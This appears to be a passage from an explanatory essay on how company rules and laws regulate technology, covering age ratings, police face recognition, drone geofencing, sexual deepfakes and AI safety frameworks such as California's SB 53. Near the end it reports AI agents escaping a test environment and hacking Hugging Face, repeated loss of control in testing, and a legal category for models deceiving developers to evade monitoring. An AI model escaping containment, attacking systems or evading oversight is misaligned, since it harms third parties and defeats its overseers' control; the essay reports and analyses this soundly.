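Parliament also tried to use the BBFC online. Ministers designated it in 2018 to check that commercial pornography sites verified their visitors' ages. In June 2019 they postponed the scheme because officials had again failed to notify the European Commission, and that October they abandoned it. The Online Safety Act 2023 gave the job to Ofcom, the public communications regulator. Since July 2025, sites that show pornography to British users have had to use effective age checks.

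### Age ratings in app stores

The American dispute has resumed over phone apps. Apple, Google and Amazon already show an age rating for each app. Apple sets the rating from a questionnaire the developer fills in, while Google relies on developers and the International Age Rating Coalition, a joint venture of ratings bodies. No law required these ratings until Texas passed its App Store Accountability Act in 2025.

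The Texas law makes app stores verify every user's age group. A parent must consent to each download or purchase by a minor and can't give blanket consent. Developers must rate each app for one of four age groups (under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult), and the store shows the parent that rating and the reasons for it. Violations can cost a store up to $10,000 each.

On 23 December 2025, nine days before the law was due to take effect, federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2025). He compared it to a law requiring every bookshop to check the age of every customer at the door. Relying partly on *Brown*, he said Texas had offered no evidence that dictionary or weather apps harmed teenagers, yet the law covered both. He also found the rating duty too vague. The Act set four age groups without explaining what content belonged in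 each, so a developer might follow an existing private standard and still break the law.

The private ratings do not match the Texas age groups exactly. The ESRB's M rating, for example, means 17 and over, so the developer of an M-rated game must choose between the group for ages 16 to 17 and the one for adults.

The Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce the law during the appeal, at first without giving reasons, as Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Block on Texas Age Requirements for Apps* (2026) reported on 28 May. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, objected that an unexplained order is almost impossible to appeal. A week later the court published its reasons in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). It treated downloading even a free app as a commercial transaction, because the user agrees to terms of service and usually provides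 personal data. Laws on commercial speech face a much easier test than the one California failed in *Brown*, so Texas needed to show only a reasonable fit between the law and its aims. It did not have to prove that voluntary ratings or parental controls were inadequate.

The court answered the vagueness objection by pointing to a defence in the Act. A developer is not liable for a wrong rating if it applied "widely adopted industry standards" consistently and in good faith. The defence gives private ratings some legal force without making them compulsory. The Act also largely avoids the delegation problem that Minnesota had, because a child needs a parent's consent for any download, whatever its rating.

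The defence may still leave the public with little influence over the ratings. If the industry's standard is too lenient, a developer who follows it in good faith is still protected, and the Act gives no official the power to correct it.

On 6 July 2026 Justice Alito refused two requests to block the law, in one-sentence orders (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). The refusals did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Utah and Louisiana have passed similar laws (Cobler and Nguyen, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, 2026). At a hearing on 4 August, the Fifth Circuit's judges debated whether an app store is more like a bookshop or a shopping mall, and they seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman (Swift, *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law*, 2026).

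Narrower age checks have a firmer legal basis. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires sites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Such laws target material that states could already keep from children, whereas the app-store law also covers newspapers and fitness trackers. But KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit* reports that a federal judge has temporarily blocked part of a Utah law aimed at companies that help people get around its checks on pornography.

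Another Texas law requires online services to filter what minors see. In July 2026 a panel of the Fifth Circuit partly upheld an order blocking it, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*. On 28 October, in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), the full court threw out the panel's opinion and agreed to rehear the case. The new decision could determine how far *Brown* still protects online services in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the three states the court covers.

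## Limits on what customers may do: police face recognition, drones and sexual imagery

Age ratings control only who may buy a game. Some technology companies have gone further and limited how customers use their products. In June 2020 three American companies stopped selling face recognition to the police. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for consumer drones, programmed its aircraft to stay away from airports. The main developers of AI image generators forbid customers to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Congress has legislated only on the last of these three subjects, sexual images, and the companies' rules had little influence on that legislation.

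### Why three companies stopped selling to the police

Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and looks for stored photographs that produce similar numbers. Police typically use it to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a frame from a shop's camera, with a database of mugshots or driving-licence photos. The software lists the people whose photos match most closely, all of whom may be innocent.

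Researchers had documented errors in this kind of software for two years before the companies acted. For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six African and European countries through three commercial programs that guess a person's gender. IBM's program was wrong about 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's was wrong about 20.8% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

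When a later study found similar errors in Amazon's Rekognition software, Amazon pointed out that guessing someone's gender is a different task from identifying them. But the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already tested identification in 2018, when it used Rekognition to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but 39% of the false matches. Amazon replied that the ACLU had accepted any match the software rated at least 80% confident, whereas Amazon advised police to require 99%. However, 80% was the default setting, and police were free to keep it.

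NIST published the most thorough evidence in December 2019, after testing 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many of the algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two Asian or two Black people than two white people, although some of the most accurate showed little difference. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition for testing.

Small error rates matter because police databases are large. If a program wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100,000, a police search of a million photographs would produce about ten false matches. If the error rate were ten times higher for one group, a search of a million photographs of people from that group would produce about 100.

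These findings gave the companies a reason to stop selling to the police, but the protests after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020 probably determined when they stopped. On 8 June IBM (2020) told five members of Congress that it no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition. It called for a national dialogue on whether the police should use the technology, and for audited tests of bias.

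Two days later Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year. In a statement reported by Fortune (2020), the company said it hoped this would give Congress time to write rules. The ACLU (2020) had led a two-year campaign against the sales, and Amazon employees had also pressed the company to end them. Microsoft then said it would not sell face recognition to American police until there was a national law (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon implements a one year moratorium on police use*).

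Courthouse News (2020) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon's pause covered federal agencies and that the company had not answered questions about it. Six days after the announcement, congressman Jimmy Gomez wrote to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, to ask how the pause would work. Gomez (2020) complained that the company had largely ignored his questions for nearly two years.

### What followed the pauses

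Congress passed no law on police face recognition during the first year of Amazon's pause. A Democratic police reform bill would have limited federal officers' use of the technology and banned its use with body cameras. The House passed the bill in 2020 and again in 2021, but the Senate never did. Amazon had presented the pause as temporary help for legislators, but in May 2021 it extended the pause until further notice. The pause is a company policy that Amazon can end whenever it likes.

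Police could also buy from other suppliers. NEC, Idemia, Rank One and Clearview AI, which has collected billions of photographs from the internet, never paused sales to police. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a shop's video. The algorithms came from NEC and Rank One, so the three companies' pauses would not have protected him even if they had begun a year earlier. Williams sued, and in a 2024 settlement Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face match. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security disclosed that NEC supplies the app that immigration officers use to scan people's faces in the street.

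IBM's promise was narrower than it sounded. In 2023 reporters revealed that the company had a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a biometrics system that would include face matching for police and immigration officers. A system built for one customer is arguably not "general purpose" software, but few readers of the 2020 letter would have expected IBM to make that distinction.

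The closest example of a private restriction becoming law came before the pauses, in Microsoft's home state. In 2018 Microsoft had called for a legal minimum to prevent what it called a race to the bottom, much as DNA suppliers later asked for a law that would bind their cheaper rivals. Microsoft proposed independent testing, human review of important decisions, and a court order for continuous surveillance of an individual. Washington State's governor signed a law containing versions of all three on 31 March 2020.

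Under the Washington law, a public agency must announce why it wants face recognition and consult the public before using it. The supplier must let outsiders test the software for accuracy and for differences between groups. Police generally need a warrant to track someone or identify them in real time, except in an emergency or when looking for a missing person. Prosecutors must tell defendants before trial if the police used the technology. Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition* describes these rules as a model for other places.

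Microsoft lobbied for the law, according to ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for the company, which gave him both expertise and a conflict of interest. Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft backed law* reports that the ACLU and the state's sheriffs and police chiefs opposed the bill for essentially opposite reasons. The law gives people no right to sue under it. ETCentric calls it more permissive than the rules of at least seven American cities that had blocked their own agencies from using face recognition. The law left local governments free to be stricter, and in 2021 King County, where Microsoft has its headquarters, banned most uses by county agencies.

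San Francisco passed the first city ban on police use of face recognition in May 2019. Some of the later bans did not last. New Orleans passed one in December 2020, but in July 2022, after a rise in violent crime, it allowed police to search for suspects in serious cases. Virginia almost entirely barred local police from using face recognition in 2021 and lifted the restriction a year later. Its new law requires software that scored at least 98% accuracy in NIST's tests, with little variation between demographic groups. Virginia thus chose which software police could buy using the same research on errors that San Francisco had cited as a reason not to buy any.

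Police have also found ways around local rules. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private network of face-recognition cameras, although the city's ordinance allowed only searches for particular suspects.

The European Union has the strictest general rule on police face recognition. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The Act also bans building face databases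 by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, which is how Clearview built its database. It permits face recognition on recorded footage under looser conditions. These rules apply whichever company supplied the software.

### DJI's flight blocks

DJI began restricting flights near airports in 2013. Its drones compared their GPS position with a map of no-fly zones and would not take off inside a zone or fly into one, a technique called geofencing. After a DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015, the company released a software update that blocked flights over central Washington.

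American politicians welcomed the update but wanted every manufacturer to do the same. Feinstein (2015) introduced a bill that June to let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require geofencing. She told the Senate that the FAA had no power to make other companies follow DJI or to choose other places that needed protection, and cited about 25 near-collisions between drones and crewed aircraft in nine months of 2014. Her co-sponsor, Charles Schumer, later proposed to write the limits into the FAA's funding bill, so that no drone could fly within two miles of an airport or above 500 feet, according to WAMC's *Schumer Seeks To Ban Drones Near Airports* (2015).

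Congress adopted neither proposal. In November 2015 DJI added temporary restrictions to its system, such as those over forest fires. It also let customers unlock some zones if they verified their identity with a phone number and credit card. In *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*, Leswing (2015) wrote that the failure of Schumer's legislation might not matter, because the industry seemed to want to solve the problem itself. A lawyer he interviewed saw the update as a way for manufacturers to "maybe hold off on draconian legislation".

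Nine years later DJI removed the blocks. From 13 January 2025, its apps in the United States showed the FAA's map and warned pilots who approached a restricted area, but let them keep flying. DJI (2025) said it had begun making the same change in Europe a year earlier.

DJI mainly argued that aviation authorities hold the pilot responsible and had never required geofencing. The FAA had instead introduced Remote ID, which makes most drones broadcast an electronic licence plate. DJI also said its airport zones did not always match the FAA's, which left pilots unsure where they were allowed to fly. A pilot with instant permission from the FAA still had to wait for DJI's staff to unlock the drone, which could delay a rescue team. The company denied that its worsening relations with the American government had influenced the decision.

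DJI's policy chief, Adam Welsh, added that geofencing was "never going to stop a bad actor" (DroneXL, 2025). That is probably right, but most people who fly drones near airports mean no harm. Brendan Schulman, who used to hold Welsh's job, said there was substantial evidence that geofencing had made flying safer, and worried most about pilots who knew little about airspace rules. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) also noted that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones weighing less than 250 grams, which makes offenders harder to trace.

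On 9 January, four days before DJI removed the blocks, a similarly light drone damaged a plane fighting the Los Angeles wildfires and put it out of service. Critics cited the accident as a reason to keep the blocks, but the pilot's lawyers later said he had relied on the geofencing and it had failed. The accident is therefore better evidence of a gap in both systems than of harm from DJI's decision.

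DJI says there is no evidence that the earlier change in Europe increased risk, but it gives no figures. The Verge's *DJI will no longer stop drones from flying over airports* reports that the company kept its blocks around British airports. If so, Europe is an imperfect test of what would happen in the United States.

European law also treats the block as optional. The regulation published by EUR-Lex (2025) defines "geo-awareness" as a function that detects a possible breach of airspace limits and alerts the pilot. A draft technical standard described in iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* covers this required function and treats geofencing as optional. European regulators had therefore made the milder part of DJI's system compulsory, and DJI then reduced its own restrictions to roughly that level. A handoff from private to public rules can weaken protection if the public rule is milder,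 because the company can then say that it does everything the authorities ask.

Some American legislators tried to bring the blocks back. In August 2025 Slotkin (2025) submitted a Senate amendment to the annual defence bill to require every civil drone to have geofencing around military bases and other sensitive sites. The same month *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Self, 2025) proposed a similar rule for the House version of the bill, but it would have covered only DJI drones.

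The federal government has since concentrated on where pilots may fly and who may sell drones. In May 2026 the FAA proposed a process for owners of sites such as refineries and state prisons to request flight restrictions, usually up to 400 feet above the property, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Process for Restricting Drone Flights Over Critical Infrastructure*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve any device that uses radio, stopped approving most new foreign-made drones in December 2025 on security grounds. Shops can keep selling models it had already approved, according to UC ANR, a branch of the University of California. In August 2026 the FCC proposed banning some of those models too, specifically DJI drones with laser sensors, according to Chen (2026), *The FCC wants to ban drones with LiDAR that it previously approved*. A sales ban does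 not restore the blocks on drones that Americans already own.

### Sexual images and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Most large AI developers forbid customers to make sexual images of real people without consent, and use filters to block such requests. In September 2024 Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI also promised the White House that they would test their models for this risk. But anyone can run a free image model on a home computer, where no supplier monitors its use, or pay for a "nudify" app that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes.

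In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used an app to turn ordinary photos of her into fake nudes and shared them on Snapchat. The pictures stayed online for almost nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are genuine or made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. For AI-made images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the image was not a matter of public concern.

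Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have also had to let people report such images. They must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), which enforces this duty. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests giving each request a tracking number so that victims can follow its progress.

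EFF and other critics fear that platforms will remove lawful pictures too. Forty-eight hours leaves little time to check a complaint, and the Act penalises platforms for failing to remove intimate pictures but protects them if they remove lawful ones in good faith. It sets no specific penalty for false reports. In March 2025 Trump told Congress that he planned to use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. A politician could try to use the process to remove an embarrassing picture that is not intimate, and a cautious platform might comply.

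The Act covers publishing and hosting an image, but not making one. If an AI model produces a fake nude that the customer never shares or threatens to share, neither the customer nor the developer has broken this law. The developers' usage limits apply earlier, when the customer types the request.

### The Grok episode

The importance of that earlier stage became clear around New Year 2026. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can post pictures on X, his social network. In late December users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to put them in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

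xAI's own policy already forbade pornographic depictions of real people, but its technical safeguards did not stop these requests. On 9 January X limited Grok's image-making on the network to paying customers, and five days later it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. X had also publicly supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the duty to remove images was still four months away.

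Governments reacted quickly, mostly by speeding up measures they had already prepared. Britain had passed a law in June 2025 against creating sexual images of adults without consent, but ministers did not bring it into force until February 2026. They had also announced in December, before the worst of the episode, that they would ban nudification tools. In March the European Parliament voted to add a similar ban to the AI Act.

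The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January, during the scandal. The bill would let victims sue people who knowingly make or share sexual fakes of them. The Senate had passed an earlier version in July 2024, after fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, but the House did not act on it. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that the new version had not passed the House by 3 August.

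### Whether company policies led to the laws

The order of events suggests that company policies did not cause these laws. Virginia extended its "revenge porn" law, which was created for genuine photographs, to faked images in 2019. AI image generators became widely available three years later, so legislators had no usage policies for those products to copy.

The wording of the federal Act also supports this conclusion. It requires websites to remove material after a complaint, whereas OpenAI and its competitors prohibit customers from making certain material. The Act's removal process resembles the one in American copyright law, under which a website takes material down after a rights-holder notifies it.

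The politics also had little to do with AI developers' rules. The FTC's chairman credited First Lady Melania Trump when enforcement began. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* describes the Act as an administration priority that passed with overwhelming support from both parties. Teenage victims such as Berry, whose stories were easier to understand than a company's terms of service, campaigned for it.

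Private rules may still have made the Act easier to pass. Meta, Google and Microsoft supported it, and the new duty cost them less than it would cost a small website because they already had systems for removing such images. Since 2021, a free service called StopNCII had let adults create a digital fingerprint of an intimate picture. Participating platforms used the fingerprint to find and remove copies without seeing the original. Legislators could therefore be fairly confident that large platforms could do what the Act required.

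Failures to enforce private rules probably mattered more. Snapchat already banned the pictures of Berry but left them online for months, and that delay became one of Cruz's main arguments for a legal deadline. Similarly, xAI's policy led nobody to legislate until Grok's users showed how little it prevented.

### Why election deepfakes turned out differently

AI companies restricted fake videos of politicians at about the same time. In January 2024 OpenAI barred customers from using its tools to impersonate candidates, and the following month 20 technology companies signed an agreement to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. If company policies were enough to produce laws, laws against election deepfakes should have followed, as they did for sexual images.

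California passed two laws on deceptive AI-made election content in September 2024. One banned the distribution of materially deceptive AI-made content about candidates in the months around an election. The other required large platforms to remove or label some of it. Christopher Kohls, who had used a cloned voice to make a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, sued immediately. The first law exempted parody only if it carried a label as large as the biggest text in the video, and a label that size would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

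In August 2025 federal judge John Mendez struck down both laws. He held that the ban on distribution violated the First Amendment because it covered far more political speech than necessary, and that California could have tried milder measures, such as publicising corrections. Courts had already struck down laws on violent video games under the same amendment. In January 2026 another federal judge struck down a similar law in Hawaii after the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, sued.

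The law on platforms failed instead because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. Congress can make exceptions to its own statute, so it could order platforms to remove sexual images even though California could not order them to remove political ones. As of August 2026, according to Steptoe, bills against deceptive election deepfakes had been introduced in Congress but had not advanced.

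Laws against sexual images have a stronger constitutional position. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld state laws against sharing genuine intimate pictures without consent, reasoning that the laws protect privacy and restrict little speech of public importance. The privacy argument is weaker for deepfakes, which reveal no real secret, but they can harm the person shown just as severely. Publishing the truth can help counter a false video of a candidate, but it does much less for a teenager whose classmates have seen a fake nude of her.

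OpenAI can have a rule against making fake speeches by candidates even where the First Amendment stops a state from banning them, but it can also drop that rule without anyone's approval.

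## AI developers' safety frameworks: from voluntary pledge to legal duty

Usage limits restrict an AI company's customers. The largest developers have also published rules for themselves, called safety frameworks, which set out what they will test a new model for and what they will do if the results are worrying. These frameworks were voluntary when the first one appeared in 2023. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, though each company still decides most of what it promises.

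### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with capability thresholds. Each one describes something a model might be able to do that would make it dangerous without extra protection. The company tests new models against the thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company must apply a safeguard listed in the framework, usually before releasing the model.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went through these steps in May 2025. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a biological or chemical weapon. To test for this, a developer can compare plans people produce with the model's help to plans produced by people who have only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold, so it released the model with filters that block answers about such weapons and with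 tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anthropic named its safeguard tiers after laboratory biosafety levels, which resemble the P1 to P4 levels in NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines.

AI developers' frameworks also have a weakness compared with the NIH system. NIH set the containment level for an experiment, and the scientist had to meet it. An AI developer sets the threshold, designs the test, judges the result and earns the revenue if the model goes on sale.

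### From company documents to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. No government could penalise a company that broke these promises, and some of the signatories missed the Paris deadline.

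California's legislature tried to go much further in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. An analysis by a California Assembly committee lists Anthropic among the new bill's supporters and two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among its opponents.

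The new law openly built on the companies' own practice. The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Only large developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, need a framework.

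The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The law requires the company to describe its approach to each subject but sets no minimum level of safety, so a company could comply by accurately describing a weak approach.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false statements about whether it is following its framework, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The FTC could also pursue some of these statements as deceptive.

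*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design the precautions, and the state checks what they report. The checking is the weak point, and the paper recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

The incident rules are narrow too. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

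- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

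A "catastrophic risk" is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The public cannot request the incident reports, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of them each year from 2027.

A large developer that breaks its own framework, or fails to publish or report what the law requires, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish basic information about new models and report incidents.

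### When a company weakens its own promise

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause even if competitors continued. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

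DNA suppliers faced the same problem when they screened orders and their competitors did not. The suppliers mostly kept screening, but Anthropic decided that it could not keep its promise alone.

Under SB 53, California can penalise a company for breaking its own safety framework, but the company can rewrite the framework first. Suppose the Responsible Scaling Policy were the framework that Anthropic had to publish under the law. Before the policy changed, Anthropic could have faced a penalty for training a model that the policy prohibited. It could have removed that risk by changing the policy and publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. It would not have needed anyone's approval, and the Attorney General could not have penalised it for giving a poor reason. After the change, Anthropic could have trained the same model without breaking its framework.

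Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy affect its duties under SB 53 only to the extent that the compliance framework relies on that policy. A developer can therefore make ambitious promises in a voluntary document and more cautious ones in the document that the state enforces.

The duty to publish a justification still has some value, because journalists, investors and employees can compare the two versions and ask why the company made the change. SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they tell the authorities that their employer has broken the law. But if the company has lawfully withdrawn a promise, these people can only try to embarrass it into restoring the promise.

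### New York and the European Union

New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

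The amendment cut the Act's maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. New York also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. As in California, a large developer must publish a framework and comply with it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

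New York is stricter in two respects. Developers must disclose incidents within 72 hours, as Pozza and colleagues note, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules. California gave no agency a similar general power, so its legislature would have to pass another bill to tighten most of SB 53. If New York's office has enough staff and uses its power, it could make developers' promises more specific without new legislation. Illinois has since passed a law on frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

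The European Union's AI Act starts from a duty to control risk. A company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

A code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts chosen by the European Commission drafted it, with comments from about a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs must write a framework, submit it to the Commission's AI Office and explain any later changes. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show the Commission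 by other means that it does.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the framework? | The company | The company | The company, following the code if it has signed |
| Who can change the public rules? | The legislature | The legislature, and a state office within its powers | The EU's legislators; the Commission oversees revisions of the code |
| May a company weaken its framework? | Yes, if it publishes its reasons | Broadly as in California, subject to any new state rules | Only if it still meets the Act's own duties |
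| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it? | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

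For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum European fine is $300 million. California would have to prove 300 violations, each deserving the highest penalty, to reach the same figure. The Commission can also restrict a model or order it withdrawn from the European market. But its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so these penalties are largely untested.

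### OpenAI and the first disputes over SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. According to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026), a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied the claim.

A more detailed accusation followed in September. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework, promising to assess each new model for the dangers of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to place it in one of three risk tiers for each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit, found OpenAI had released three models since May without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI had assessed two of them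 under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that document does not include loss of control.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices match regulators' requirements. That is a weak defence if the newer document promises an assessment that the older one leaves out. The defence would be stronger if OpenAI had assigned the tiers privately, because it would then have followed its framework. But SB 53 also requires the company to publish a summary of the results for each new model, so the state could still ask why it had not done so.

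Even if the state won, the penalty would be small. Three releases without tiers would cost at most $3 million if each release is one violation, or $12 million if each of the four missing tiers counts separately. The law has no rule for counting violations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors that month. OpenAI could also avoid future violations by deleting the tiers from its framework and publishing a reason.

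In Europe, OpenAI would find it harder to delete the four dangers from its framework, because signatories to the EU code must assess the same four. The framework therefore seems to have been designed partly for European regulators, and California can penalise the company for not following it.

The incident that mattered most to the public fell largely outside SB 53. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

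No injuries were reported, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The attack could have counted as a critical safety incident only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to evade its controls and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack and that Wiener regards this as a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it.

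California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI and served it with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigators. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

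The first page of the complaint cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its internal policies. The older laws are useful because they let a judge order a company to change its conduct, while the penalty clause in SB 53 allows only monetary penalties. California does not appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 yet.

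Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that private plaintiffs have also sued OpenAI over the attack under a California law against computer hacking. If either case succeeds, it could change how developers test their models more than the duty to follow a framework has.

### The White House accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor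 should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

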